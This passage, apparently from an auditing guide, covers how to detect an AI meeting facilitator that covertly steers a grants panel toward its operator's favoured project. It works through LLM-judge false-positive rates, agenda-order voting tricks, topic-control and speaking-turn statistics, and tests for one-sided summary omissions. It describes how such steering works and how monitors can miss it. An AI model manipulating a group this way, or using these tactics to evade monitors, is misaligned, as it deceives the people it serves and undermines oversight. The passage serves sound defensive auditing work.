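When not told what to look for, GPT-4.1 had a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.19. Its precision would be 81% at 50% prevalence, 32% at 10%, and about 4% at 1%, where the calculation is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.188).

Telling the judge what to look for raises precision at 1% prevalence only to about 8%. GPT-5.4 reaches 7% without a description of the manipulation. Among the judges given no description, o3 has the highest precision, at 14%, because it rarely flags anything, but it misses most of the manipulation. The courtroom detector's precision would be about 2%.

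The study's worked example needs a correction. GPT-4.1, judging whether answers were unjustified refusals, caught 99% of the cases and wrongly flagged 24% of the other answers. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, put precision at 0.02 when prevalence is 5%, with 5 true and 243 false flags per 1,000 answers. Those counts fit a prevalence of 0.5%. At 5%, the formula gives about 50 true and 232 false flags, so precision is about 0.18, nine times the original figure. The revised version replaces the figures with the statement that precision collapses. The general point still holds, since most flags are false even at 5%.

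If 1% of panels are steered and the detector catches 80% of them, its false positive rate must be about 0.8% or lower for at least half of its flags to be correct. To be confident that the rate is that low, an auditor would need to see no flags in roughly 370 innocent meetings, because a detector with a false positive rate of 0.8% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. The study had only about 200 innocent answers per category, so even GPT-4.1's perfect score on invented consensus is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.5%.

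### Setting up the screen

The auditor has to decide how much text the judge sees at once. Judging each message separately hides omissions and produces more false alarms. If a facilitator sends 40 messages and the judge wrongly flags 1% of innocent messages, an innocent meeting has about a one-in-three chance of at least one flag, assuming the errors are independent.

*HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) uses a running score as a compromise for a related problem, in which users ask an AI system, over a five-turn conversation, to help them manipulate someone close to them. The system gives each turn a risk score and adds it to 85% of the previous total. It steps in when a single turn scores at least 5 or the total reaches 6. Four turns scoring 2 each would produce totals of 2, 3.7, 5.1 and 6.4, so the system would stop the conversation at the fourth turn even though no single turn came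 near 5.

With DeepSeek-v4-flash as the assistant, 47% of conversations ended in harmful help without a safeguard. Three general-purpose filters that classified turns one at a time reduced that to between 30% and 45%, and the version of HRGuard that checks the assistant's replies reduced it to 3%. Memory can't explain all of this difference, because HRGuard's labels were written for relationship manipulation and, in the main test, the researchers told it which users were the attackers.

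The settings would also need changing for a longer meeting, because a facilitator whose messages each scored a mild 1 would reach the limit at its fifteenth message. For the grants panel, giving the judge the whole transcript and the written reviews makes more sense, because the evidence is spread across both.

A judge can be asked a general question about manipulation or given a list of named behaviours. Srivastav and colleagues also tried giving judges all ten definitions at once. GPT-4.1 missed only 9% of the manipulation but flagged 29% of the innocent answers. At 1% prevalence, that makes its precision slightly worse than with no definitions. Asking about each behaviour separately also raises the number of false positives. Ten questions with a false positive rate of 10% each would produce at least one flag in 65% of innocent meetings if the errors were independent.

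The judge should probably answer a short list of questions about this kind of meeting. "Did any recap leave out an objection?" is easier to check than "Did anyone manipulate?", because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's intent. The judge should quote the messages behind each answer so that a person can verify them. One general question is also worth including, in case the steering takes a form that nobody listed. The auditor should decide on the questions, and how many positive answers flag a meeting, before reading any suspected meetings. The auditor should then measure the false positive rate on meetings whose facilitator had no stake in the result.

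Even a weak judge can save work if the auditor uses it only as a first screen. If 10 of 1,000 panels were steered, a judge with GPT-4.1's error rates without a description would flag 8 of those 10 and 188 of the other 990. A person could then read 196 transcripts instead of 1,000 and could still find most of the steering. The auditor can also pool the scores from many meetings run by the same facilitator.

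This saving depends on error rates measured on overt manipulation, which may not hold for a facilitator that steers subtly. In the worst case, the judge flags steered panels no more often than innocent ones, so the 19% of panels it flags contain only 19% of the steering. The auditor can check for this by also reading a random sample of the unflagged panels. If steering is as common there as in the flagged panels, the judge is no better than random selection.

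## Measuring control of the agenda and of speaking turns

Whoever sets the order of business can sometimes decide the result without persuading anyone. A judge looking for manipulative wording will probably miss this, but an auditor can count how often each participant changes the subject and how many speaking turns each one gets.

### How the order of votes can pick the winner

Suppose the panel votes on two projects at a time, and the winner then goes up against the third. Two reviewers rank the projects A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. Three of the five then prefer A to B, four prefer B to C, and three prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a circle, called a voting cycle, so the order of the votes determines the winner.

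| First vote | Result | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 3–2 | A against C | C, by 3–2 |
| B against C | B wins 4–1 | B against A | A, by 3–2 |
| A against C | C wins 3–2 | C against B | B, by 4–1 |

The project that enters last wins every time. A facilitator that favours A only has to say, "Let's settle B and C first."

This works because of the cycle. A project that could beat each of the others head to head would win in any order, as long as the reviewers voted according to their rankings. An auditor with those rankings can quickly check whether the order could have mattered.

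How the facilitator groups the options can matter just as much. The question "Do we want to serve patients directly or train staff?" sets A and B against C. If each reviewer votes for the side that contains their favourite, C loses 4–1, and A then beats B. "Technology or people?" sets A against B and C, and B goes on to win. "Do we want to pay for a vehicle?" sets B, the mobile clinic, against A and C, and C goes on to win.

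However, people may choose between groups in other ways. If each reviewer votes to keep out their least favourite project, the question about serving patients or training staff leads to a 3–2 win for C. Predicting the effect of an agenda therefore requires knowing how people vote as well as what they want.

### The flying club

In *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, Levine and Plott (1975) developed a mathematical model of how an agenda influences group decisions and applied it to a real one. They belonged to a large flying club that had to choose which aircraft to provide for its members. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those (*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, 1978). The club would meet once and decide by majority vote. Levine and Plott had their own preferences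 about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda.

They present this case and several series of laboratory experiments as evidence that how alternatives are grouped has a major influence on what a group chooses, and that this influence is systematic enough to model. In 1978 they concluded that control through the agenda alone appeared possible within a range of circumstances, but nobody yet knew its limits.

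Plott and Merlob (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, tested a stronger form of control, in which an organizer tries to make a group of ten people choose a particular one of 15 options. The organizer knows something about members' preferences but can't bribe anyone, remove options or dictate the choice. Instead, the organizer splits the group into two subcommittees, decides which options each considers, appoints the chairs, and sets the default that applies if a subcommittee agrees on nothing else. Each subcommittee picks one option by majority rule, and the whole group then votes between the two.

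The researchers used game theory to predict which option each arrangement would produce. They chose different target options and reorganized the group to favor each one, without changing anyone's preferences. The groups tended to choose the target, and participants, who didn't know the purpose of the arrangement, thought the process was fair. A facilitator that assigns people to breakout rooms has similar powers, so an auditor should ask for records of who was in each room and what they discussed.

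### Voters who look ahead

So far, the reviewers have voted for whichever project they prefer at each step. Strategic voters also consider how each vote affects the final result. When the panel votes on B against C first, they know that A would beat B but lose to C in the second vote, so the first vote is effectively a choice between A and C. The two reviewers who rank the projects B, C, A therefore vote for C instead of B, and C wins.

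That ruins the facilitator's original plan, but it can still get A chosen by holding the vote on A against C first. Strategic reviewers will realize that C would lose to B in the second round, whereas A would beat B. They are therefore choosing between A and B as the final outcome, and a majority prefers A, so A wins. In this three-way cycle, when reviewers look ahead, the facilitator needs a different order of votes but can still control the outcome.

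With more options, strategic voting can limit that power. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a committee chooses among four policies. The agenda-setter ranks them w, x, y, z, and the default is z. Majorities prefer w to x, x to y and y to z, but they also prefer y to w, and z to both w and x.

If the agenda-setter must announce the whole sequence of proposals in advance, strategic voters will never let it reach w, because z *covers* w. This means that a majority prefers z to w and that anything a majority prefers to z also beats w. The best outcome the agenda-setter can get is x.

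Ali and colleagues show that the agenda-setter can get w after all if it has three rounds and chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote. In the last round, it will propose the policy it likes best among those that can beat the current one. It therefore replaces z with y, y with x, or x with w. In the first round, the agenda-setter proposes y. Voters can work out that accepting y will eventually lead to w and that rejecting it will lead to x. A majority prefers w to x, so y passes, followed by x and then w.

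This works from any starting point if there are enough rounds and if, for every policy except the agenda-setter's favourite, there is another that both the agenda-setter and a majority prefer. In the grants panel's cycle, that second condition holds if the facilitator ranks the projects A, B, C, but not if it ranks them A, C, B, because only B can beat C and the facilitator likes B least.

*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Earlier work found that strategic voting greatly weakens agenda-setters, but it assumed one special type of agenda. When the analysis includes the other types that parliamentary practice allows, agenda-setters have more influence than the earlier work found.

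An AI facilitator that reads the replies before writing its next question has the flexibility Ali and colleagues describe. But in their model, voters can foresee the results of later votes, which five people in a fast chat probably can't. The actual panel also held only one vote, on all three projects at once, so the order of votes cannot explain A's win, and the auditor has to look at the discussion before the vote.

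### Inferring who changes the subject

Speaker Identity for Topic Segmentation (SITS) is a statistical model that estimates how likely each participant is to change the topic. Nguyen, Boyd-Graber and colleagues built it to find influential speakers from transcripts alone, without anyone labeling the topics first (*Modeling Topic Control to Detect Influence in Conversations using Nonparametric Topic Models*, 2014).

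In SITS, a topic is a set of probabilities for words. One topic might give high probabilities to "phone", "download" and "reminder", and another to "van", "driver" and "village". The model treats each turn as a mixture of topics and ignores word order within the turn.

It then assumes a simple account of how people produce a conversation:

1. Each speaker has a fixed probability of changing the topic, called their topic shift tendency.
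2. The first turn always starts a new topic. At every later turn, the speaker in effect flips a coin weighted by that tendency.
3. If the coin says "stay", the turn uses the same mixture of topics as the previous turn. If it says "shift", the turn gets a new mixture.
4. The speaker draws each word from one of the topics in the mixture.

Only the words and the speakers' names are visible, so a computer has to infer the topics and shifts from them. It starts with random guesses, then repeatedly revises its guess for each word and turn using all the other guesses. After thousands of rounds, the estimated probability that a turn was a shift is the proportion of guesses that marked it as one.

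Two things determine each guess about a shift. One is whether the words fit better with the preceding turns or as the start of something new. The other is the speaker's record elsewhere:

probability of a shift, from the record alone = (S₁ + γ) / (S₁ + S₀ + 2γ)

Here S₁ is the number of the speaker's other turns currently marked as shifts, S₀ is the number not marked, and γ is a constant that keeps the estimate away from 0 and 1 when there are few turns.

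Suppose γ is 1 and the facilitator has 18 other turns, eight of them marked as shifts. Its probability of a shift is then 9/20, or 45%. Omar also has 18 other turns but only one shift, so his probability is 2/20, or 10%. If each writes the same ambiguous message, whose words are five times as likely under a new topic as under the old one, the model would give an 80% probability that the facilitator changed the topic but only 36% that Omar did.

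Using a speaker's record of changing the subject is reasonable when dividing a transcript into topics. In two comparable versions of the model, adding speaker identity cut the error rate from 59% to 40% in the 2008 US election debates and from 34% to 29% in research meetings. The error rate is the chance of wrongly judging whether two points a fixed distance apart belong to the same segment, here at the longest distance tested. For an auditor, though, using the record is a problem, because the model will attribute doubtful cases to a facilitator who has often changed the subject before.

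### Topic control and influence

Nguyen's team tested SITS on *Crossfire*, a CNN debate programme, and on Wikipedia discussion pages. Trained annotators marked the influential participants, and the researchers compared four ways of ranking speakers. The weighted version gives less weight to topic shifts by speakers who change the topic constantly. The table shows how often a randomly chosen influential speaker would rank above a randomly chosen non-influential one. Guessing would score 50%.

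| Speakers ranked by | *Crossfire* | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 80% | 73% |
| Number of words | 78% | 73% |
| Topic shifts | 86% | 75% |
| Topic shifts, weighted | 87% | 75% |

Measuring topic shifts worked better than simple counting, but on Wikipedia the gain was only about two percentage points. The comparison also favours SITS, because participants could qualify as influencers by starting a topic shift that steered the conversation in a different direction. The study therefore shows that SITS can find people who redirect conversations, but it is weaker evidence that those people change anyone's mind.

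Nguyen and colleagues similarly note that a debate moderator's questions may set the agenda while having little influence on how the candidates respond. In the 2008 presidential debates, the three moderators had much higher topic shift tendencies than either candidate. Gwen Ifill, who moderated the vice-presidential debate, had a tendency barely higher than the candidates' and indistinguishable from Sarah Palin's, which fits criticism at the time that Ifill was too passive.

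*Measuring Agenda-Setting Power in Political Discourse* (Rossiter, 2019), a draft paper, applied SITS to the three 2016 debates between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump and found a different pattern. The moderators scored low, probably because they spent many of their turns enforcing time limits and repeating questions. Audience members, who only asked new questions, scored much higher. A facilitator can therefore score low while closely controlling the meeting in other ways.

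Rossiter also measured which topics the candidates moved the conversation to. For each topic, she divided its share of the words in the turns where a candidate changed the subject by its share of the words in the debates as a whole. A ratio of two means that the candidate moved to that topic twice as often as its overall share would suggest. Clinton's ratio was about two for women's and children's issues and Russian hacking, and Trump's was about two for foreign policy and immigration. An auditor needs a measure like this of where a speaker takes the conversation. If A's strengths take up 30% of the words in a meeting but 60% of the words in the facilitator's topic-changing turns, the ratio is again two.

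In another test, ten groups of four people at Brigham Young University discussed its dress and grooming rules. Topic shift tendency had almost no correlation with a person's share of talking time (0.11) or of comments (0.00), so it measures something different from talkativeness. People with a high topic shift tendency changed their attitudes less. That could mean they steered the group, or that people with firm views like to choose the subject.

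Unlike a tendency, a raw count of topic shifts grows with the number of turns. *Power of Confidence* (Prabhakaran, Arora and Rambow, 2014) found this in 20 Republican primary debates. Candidates who led in the polls tried to change the topic more often, but the relationship disappeared when attempts were counted per turn, because leading candidates took more turns. A shift counted as successful if the new topic lasted at least three turns. The leaders had more successful shifts, but their success rate was no higher. An auditor should therefore report shifts per turn and the share that succeed.

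Short messages are another problem. In Rossiter's simulations, SITS identified shifts almost perfectly when turns had 50 words but missed many when they had five or ten, as messages in a text chat often do. Simpler methods, which compare each turn with the one before, did little better than guessing. But she generated the simulated conversations using the assumptions of SITS, so the simpler methods might do better on real ones.

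### Language models in place of topic models

Researchers now often use language models for this, because they can name a topic in plain words and link a question like "What about after year one?" to the maintenance budget. *Walking through Discussions* (2026) describes a system for analysing group discussions that uses a language model to label whom each utterance answers and to match each stretch of talk to a list of expected topics. The system records a change of topic only when another topic has been more relevant for several stretches in a row, so a passing remark doesn't count.

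These models can give different answers each time, so *CIG* (2026), a method for measuring how much information each contribution adds to a deliberation, runs the model five times and pools the results. Each run gives one vote to the turn it marks as the start of a topic and half a vote to the turns on either side. If three runs mark turn 12, one marks turn 13 and one marks turn 14, then turn 12 gets 3.5 votes, turn 13 gets 3 and turn 14 gets 1.5. The boundary goes at turn 12, but the narrow margin shows that its exact position is uncertain.

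*DASH* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for radio traffic between ships that also gives a reason and a confidence score for each segment. The reasons make checking easier, but a plausible one may not be why the model made its choice.

For the grants panel, the auditor could use a language model to label each message with the project and issue it concerns, such as "A, maintenance budget". Removing the speakers' names first would keep the labels from being biased toward showing the facilitator changing the topic. The auditor can then restore the names and count how often each speaker changed the topic. A person should check a sample of the labels, particularly if the facilitator runs on the same model.

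Topic labels miss some of what facilitators do. *WHoW* (2024) labels each sentence a moderator says by its motive, its immediate function and the person it addresses. For example, "Remember, about 30 seconds is what you'll get" is coordination, and a summary of what somebody said is interpretation. *Moderation Matters* (2025) applies the same scheme to group discussions among people learning English. With these labels, an auditor can tell a moderator who hurries speakers along from one who rarely intervenes, even if neither changes the topic much.

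### Counting turns and invitations

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for groups of agents that each hold part of the evidence. The controller chooses what kind of contribution the group needs next, but never answers the question or supplies facts. A fixed rule then selects the speaker. To challenge or clarify a view, the rule picks the agent that disagrees most with the group. To bring out new evidence, it picks the one that has spoken least. The groups made more accurate decisions than groups with a fixed speaking order, though this was partly due to the choice of contribution.

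Under both rules, the answer an agent supports affects whether it is chosen only through its distance from the group. A biased facilitator could use the same method to call on whichever agent would help its preferred answer.

The measures below require only a transcript and the reviewers' initial rankings, which show who supported A before the meeting.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Pattern that would help A | Innocent explanation |
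|---|---|---|---|
| Share of turns and words | Divide each reviewer's total by the total for all reviewers | A's supporters have more than their share | They write more without any prompting |
| Invitations | Record whom the facilitator calls on and who spoke just before | A's supporters get the floor after objections to A | They know most about A |
| Last word | Record the last reviewer to make a real point before the vote | It is usually a supporter of A | They are quiet, and the facilitator invites quiet people |
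| Interruptions | Count how often the facilitator moves on before anyone responds to a point | It cuts off objections to A more than others | Time is short when A comes up |
| Unanswered points | Find the share of each reviewer's questions and objections that get no reply | A's critics get fewer replies | Their points need no reply |

How evenly people share speaking turns isn't enough to determine whether someone steered the conversation. In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, turns were no more equal with a facilitator than without one, although some allocations to charities changed.

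Invitations are more informative because the facilitator chooses them. Suppose two of the five reviewers support A, and one of the other three raises an objection. Two of the four remaining reviewers are supporters, so a facilitator picking at random would call on a supporter half the time. Calling on a supporter after 13 of 20 objections would be weak evidence of steering, since chance alone would produce at least that many about 13% of the time. Chance would produce the same proportion or higher over 40 objections, at least 26, about 4% of the time.

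To find unanswered points, the auditor must know which messages respond to which. Language models are not yet fully reliable at this. Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* that the best model they tested was worse than people at identifying whom a speaker in a recorded meeting was addressing. But language models were better than people at predicting who would speak next. That might help an auditor estimate how often A's supporters would have spoken without the facilitator's invitations, as long as the model doesn't see those invitations.

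### Testing the last word

The effect of speaking position is not settled, even for agents. *When Order Matters* (2026) studies a bias linked to speaking first in debates between language models. It also cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which viewpoints that came later in the text an agent read had more influence on the outcome. The situations differ because the first speaker can affect what everyone else says, whereas Zhang and colleagues rearranged views that the agents had already written. An auditor can record both the speaking order and the order of views in the text an agent reads, but should decide in advance which to test.

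Suppose the auditor chooses to measure who speaks last, and examines 12 meetings. Call the operator's favourite project in each meeting A. Each meeting has five reviewers, two of whom initially ranked A first. One of A's initial supporters spoke last in nine meetings. If every reviewer were equally likely to speak last, the expected number would be 4.8.

The probability of exactly k such meetings out of 12 is the number of ways to choose k meetings, multiplied by 0.4 to the power k and 0.6 to the power 12 − k. The auditor adds the probabilities for nine or more:

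- nine meetings: 220 × 0.4⁹ × 0.6³ = 1.25%
- ten meetings: 66 × 0.4¹⁰ × 0.6² = 0.25%
- eleven meetings: 12 × 0.4¹¹ × 0.6 = 0.03%
- twelve meetings: 0.4¹² = 0.002%

The p-value totals about 1.5%. It is not the probability that the facilitator is innocent. Trying ten unrelated measures would give about a 14% chance of at least one result this extreme.

Real panels won't all have exactly two supporters, but a permutation test can handle this. It keeps the speaking order fixed and shuffles the label "supporter of A" among the reviewers within each meeting. After 10,000 shuffles, the auditor counts how many gave supporters the last word at least as often as in the real meetings. The test also works for invitations, where several choices in one meeting may depend on one another.

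Neither test rules out the possibility that the facilitator always invites the person who has said least. To check, the auditor should look at meetings where the quietest reviewer was a critic of A. If the facilitator repeatedly passes over that critic to invite a talkative supporter, it isn't following that rule.

### Separating steering from the job

A facilitator's job includes changing topics and choosing speakers, so a high score for control is weak evidence of steering. If a suspected facilitator starts 70% of the new topics in its meetings and other facilitators start 68% in similar meetings, then 70% is not unusual. The auditor should compare facilitators that have the same instructions and time limit, because one that must cover three projects in forty minutes has to interrupt more than one that has all afternoon.

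Even a large difference may be a matter of style, since some facilitators are strict with everybody. The auditor therefore also has to test whether the control consistently helps one option.

One way to measure control of the agenda is to compare how many messages a facilitator allows after objections to different projects before moving on. Suppose the suspected facilitator allows an average of 2.1 messages after an objection to its operator's favourite and 4.3 after an objection to a rival, while other facilitators allow 3.4 and 3.5. The gap is 2.2 messages for the suspected facilitator and 0.1 for the others. A generally brisk style can't explain the difference of 2.1 messages between those gaps.

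The direction of steering can be hard to judge from speaking time alone. A had 26 of the panel's 40 minutes, which looks like favouritism, but the reviewers used some of that time to raise four objections. A facilitator that wanted to protect A might have given it less time and ended the discussion before Petra mentioned smartphones. The auditor should record whether each stretch of discussion helped or hurt a project, ideally using coders who don't know which project the operator favours.

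The objections may also differ in seriousness. If those to A were trivial and those to B were serious, a good facilitator would spend longer on B. The auditor can ask the coders to rate how serious each objection is, then compare only those with similar ratings. If the facilitator still moves on sooner from objections to its operator's favourite, and the favourite changes from meeting to meeting, the quality of the projects is an unlikely explanation.

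## Checking summaries for selective omission

The facilitator's recap mentioned two of the four objections to A, but four objections are too few for a statistical test. A written summary of a whole meeting may draw on dozens of points, so an auditor can check whether it includes points for A more often than points against it.

### The retention test

A point is a single claim that somebody could dispute, such as "the pilot covered only 40 patients". The test has five steps:

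1. Split the transcript into points. A long message may contain several.
2. Label each point with its speaker and the option it favours, if any. The people doing this should not have seen the summary and, ideally, should not know which project the operator favours.
3. Split the summary into points and match each one to the part of the transcript it came from.
4. Mark each transcript point as kept, weakened or dropped. "Some concerns about the pilot" is a weakened version of the point about 40 patients.
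5. For each side, divide the number of points kept by the total. This is the retention rate.

The auditor should decide in advance whether a weakened point counts as kept, and whether an objection that three reviewers raise is one point or three.

*Spot the BlindSpots* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2025) used a similar procedure to study how 20 models summarized 2,500 real customer-service calls. GPT-4o labelled each speaking turn, and each claim in the summary, by features such as topic and sentiment. One measure compares how common each label is in the call and in the summary. The other, coverage, is the share of the labels in a call that appear at least once in its summary. Coverage wouldn't catch much favouritism, because a summary with twelve points for A and one against it would cover both sides.

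Suppose a meeting produced 20 points for A and 20 against, and the summary keeps 12 of the first group and 6 of the second. The retention rates are 60% and 30%. If the summarizer paid no attention to sides, the best estimate of its overall rate would be 18 out of 40, or 45%. The z-score divides the gap between the two rates by the typical size of a gap due to chance:

z = (0.60 − 0.30) / √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/20 + 1/20)) = 0.30 / 0.157 ≈ 1.9

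Chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time, though that figure is only approximate with so few points. A permutation test that shuffles the labels "for A" and "against A" among the 40 points gives about 11%, so one such summary is weak evidence of selective omission.

If the summaries of five separate meetings show the same pattern, the totals are 60 of 100 and 30 of 100. The z-score rises to about 4.3, which chance would produce roughly once in 50,000 tries. This assumes the five results are independent, which they wouldn't be if one model had summarized the same meeting five times.

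Even a z-score of 4.3 shows only that the summarizer treated the two sides differently. The points for A may have been more important, or people may have repeated them more often. The auditor should therefore have other summarizers work from the same transcripts. If they keep 50% of the points for A and 40% of those against, then 10 percentage points of the original 30-point gap are normal and 20 still need explaining.

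The test also assumes that a fair summary keeps the same proportion of each side's points. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026), a study of political balance in news summaries, distinguishes this standard from giving each side equal space. Suppose a meeting produced 30 points for A and 10 against, and the summary keeps nine of each. The two sides get equal space, but the summary keeps 30% of the points for A and 90% of the points against. A facilitator told to present both sides equally would produce this result without favouring anyone, so the auditor needs to know the facilitator's instructions.

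### Accurate but one-sided

Retention rates measure only one way in which a summary can go wrong. The table separates five checks, with examples from the grants panel.

| Check | Question | How a summary could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does the transcript support each statement, and did the named person say it? | It says that Nils praised the pilot |
| Coverage | Which points are missing? | It omits smartphones and the failed app |
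| Emphasis | How much space does each point get? | It gives the hospitals three sentences and all four objections half a sentence |
| Order | What comes first, and is the sequence of events right? | It opens with A's strengths and puts the objections last |
| Framing | What do the wording and tone imply? | It says A's team "would need to address" the budget, as if A had already won |

A summary can pass the first check and fail the other four. For this reason, *SAUCE* (2026), a method for scoring summaries of conversations, scores accuracy and coverage separately. In one example, transcription and translation errors made a summary more general. It still described the topics accurately, so its accuracy score held up there, but its coverage score fell because details were missing.

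A single quality score can hide such problems. In the customer-service study, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues wrote a prompt to correct the biases they had found and tried it on nine models. Average coverage rose by 3.6 percentage points, but a language-model judge scored all nine models lower on quality than before. An auditor who relied on that judge would have preferred the more biased summaries.

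The auditor should also record which side each omission helps. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) contains a guide that identifies the side helped by several kinds of slant. For example, cherry-picking favours whatever the selected facts support, and leaving out background favours the interpretation that the background would undermine.

A language model can do much of this checking, but it should not be the model that wrote the summary, because models tend to prefer their own text when judging summaries. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) provides a way to test a judge before using it. It contains 192 conversations with summaries, labelled for ten types of error. None of the summaries shows bias based on a speaker's identity, so a judge could do well on this test and still miss favouritism towards particular people.

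### Could the omission change a decision?

Some omissions don't matter. If every reviewer already knew that a third of patients had no smartphone, leaving it out of the recap may have changed nothing.

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) tested whether omissions affect judgments, using 300 sections of company filings. GPT-5.4-mini cut each section to about 4% of its length. Two other models then judged whether the outlook for the company's shares was good, bad or neutral, once from the full text and once from the summary. The two judgments differed for 31.5% of the filings. Rereading the full text changed the judgment for only 7.0%, so inconsistency in the judging models explains little of the difference. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries.

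The researchers then added the missing context back to the summaries that had changed a judgment. This restored the original judgment in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of random or routine facts, so the context itself mattered more than the added length.

An auditor can do the same with the grants panel by having several models rank the projects from the transcript, from the summary, and from the summary with the two missing objections restored. If project A comes first only when the objections are missing, the omission could have changed the decision. As a control, the auditor can restore two other omitted points chosen at random. This evidence is indirect because the reviewers attended the meeting and may have remembered what the summary left out. The test is more informative about people who read only the summary.

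Lee and colleagues also found that different summarizing models pushed judgments in different directions. When two models summarized the same filing, the resulting judgments agreed only about 75% of the time. An auditor who wants to know whether the company's instructions slanted the summary should therefore run the same model with neutral instructions. That comparison would miss a bias in the model itself, which the auditor can find only by comparing the summary with ones written by different models or people.

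### What honest summarizers leave out

Models treat speakers unequally even when nobody has asked them to favour anyone. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, measured this in 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with a total of 1,242 speeches. Five models produced 2,000 summaries, using four methods and both original and translated transcripts.

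Another model, Qwen3, then read each summary and reconstructed its account of each speaker. The researchers compared this with the speaker's actual speech using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. Comparing the whole summary with the whole debate would have missed errors about who said what. In a toy debate about buying doughnuts, swapping two speakers' positions lowered the overall score from 0.79 to 0.72, while an honest paraphrase lowered it to 0.62. With each speaker scored separately, the swap lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.50. But the paraphrase still scored only 0.56, so the measure remains sensitive to wording.

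The table shows scores derived from the researchers' published statistical model for the first speaker, a middle speaker and the last speaker. "One step" means the language model summarized the whole debate at once. In the hierarchical method, it first summarized each speech under headings such as position and argument, then combined the results by theme and wrote the final summary.

| Summarizer | One step: first | Middle | Last | Hierarchical: first | Middle | Last |
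|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Four of the five models represented the middle speakers least well. The hierarchical method made the scores more even, though in the Claude models this was partly because the first speaker's score fell. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the effect of speaking order.

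This matters for the grants panel because the case for A came first and the objections came later. An honest summarizer that pays most attention to the beginning would appear to favour A. The auditor can allow for this by comparing retention rates for points from the same part of the meeting.

Speakers of languages other than English also fared worse with the Claude models. The gap was largest for languages with little text available for training, which the researchers estimated from the number of Wikipedia articles. It persisted when the models worked from official English translations, and the hierarchical method mostly did not help. Translation, or the software that compared texts across languages, may have caused some of the gap.

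The Claude models represented left-of-centre parties more fully than others, and so did Phi-4 once the hierarchical method had reduced the effect of speaking order. The difference came mainly from how much of each speech the summaries included, and less from misreporting. The analysis adjusted for speaking order but not for language, so the effects of party and language may overlap.

**Minority opinions.** *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined summaries of written comments from the public. The researchers asked ten questions on topics such as tipping and health insurance, and 300 Americans answered each one. Eighteen models summarized the answers, and a small model trained on people's ratings scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each answer.

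Answers that software identified as unusual in meaning scored about 0.036 lower on average than the rest, compared with about 0.001 lower for randomly chosen groups of the same size. The gap is consistent across models but small. Some of it may come from the scoring model, whose ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48) and which may be worse at recognizing unusual answers. In a separate test on tariffs, people who said their own views differed from most Americans' scored up to 0.08 lower than everyone else.

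An auditor should therefore expect honest summaries to underrepresent minority views somewhat. If only Ruth supported A at the start, this tendency would work against A, so it could not explain a summary that favours A.

Unlike the parliamentary study, this one found no meaningful effect of order. But it tested only two summarizers for order effects, and they summarized a list of separate comments, not a debate with named speakers. The auditor should measure the effect of order on transcripts like those under investigation and keep the summaries the same length, because models that shortened calls more in the customer-service study tended to distort them more.

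In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2026) studied 15,499 short summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC articles. They counted a summary as framed if its emphasis, omissions or wording favoured a particular interpretation. In one example, a person's summary named the unexpected meats sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a system's summary described a "growing scandal".

Three GPT models voted on whether each summary was framed, and the researchers checked 320 of the labels against expert judgment. Experts agreed with 78% of the "framed" labels and judged 16% of the summaries labelled "not framed" to be framed. The researchers used these figures to correct the totals. For example, if the models labelled 60% of a set as framed, the corrected rate would be 0.60 × 0.78 + 0.40 × 0.16, or about 53%.

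That is roughly the rate for political summaries written by people. For health and science, the human rate was 31%, and many of the larger models exceeded both. The systems date from GPT-4 or earlier, so current rates may differ. Since even human summaries are often framed, a frame in the facilitator's recap is weak evidence of steering.

The direction of the framing is more informative. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) found that four small or older models changed the overall sentiment of a text in about 22% of summaries. In news interviews, though, the shifts went both ways, with 7–9% of summaries moving from neutral to negative and 9–13% from negative to neutral. An auditor should look for changes that repeatedly help the same project.

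### Speaking for the notetaker

Participants can also influence what a summary includes. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, argue that people will learn to address the software as well as their colleagues. They expect speakers to use phrases such as "key takeaway" and "action item", which match the headings in many automatic summaries. Speakers may keep statements short, repeat them, and make them early in the meeting or when the topic changes.

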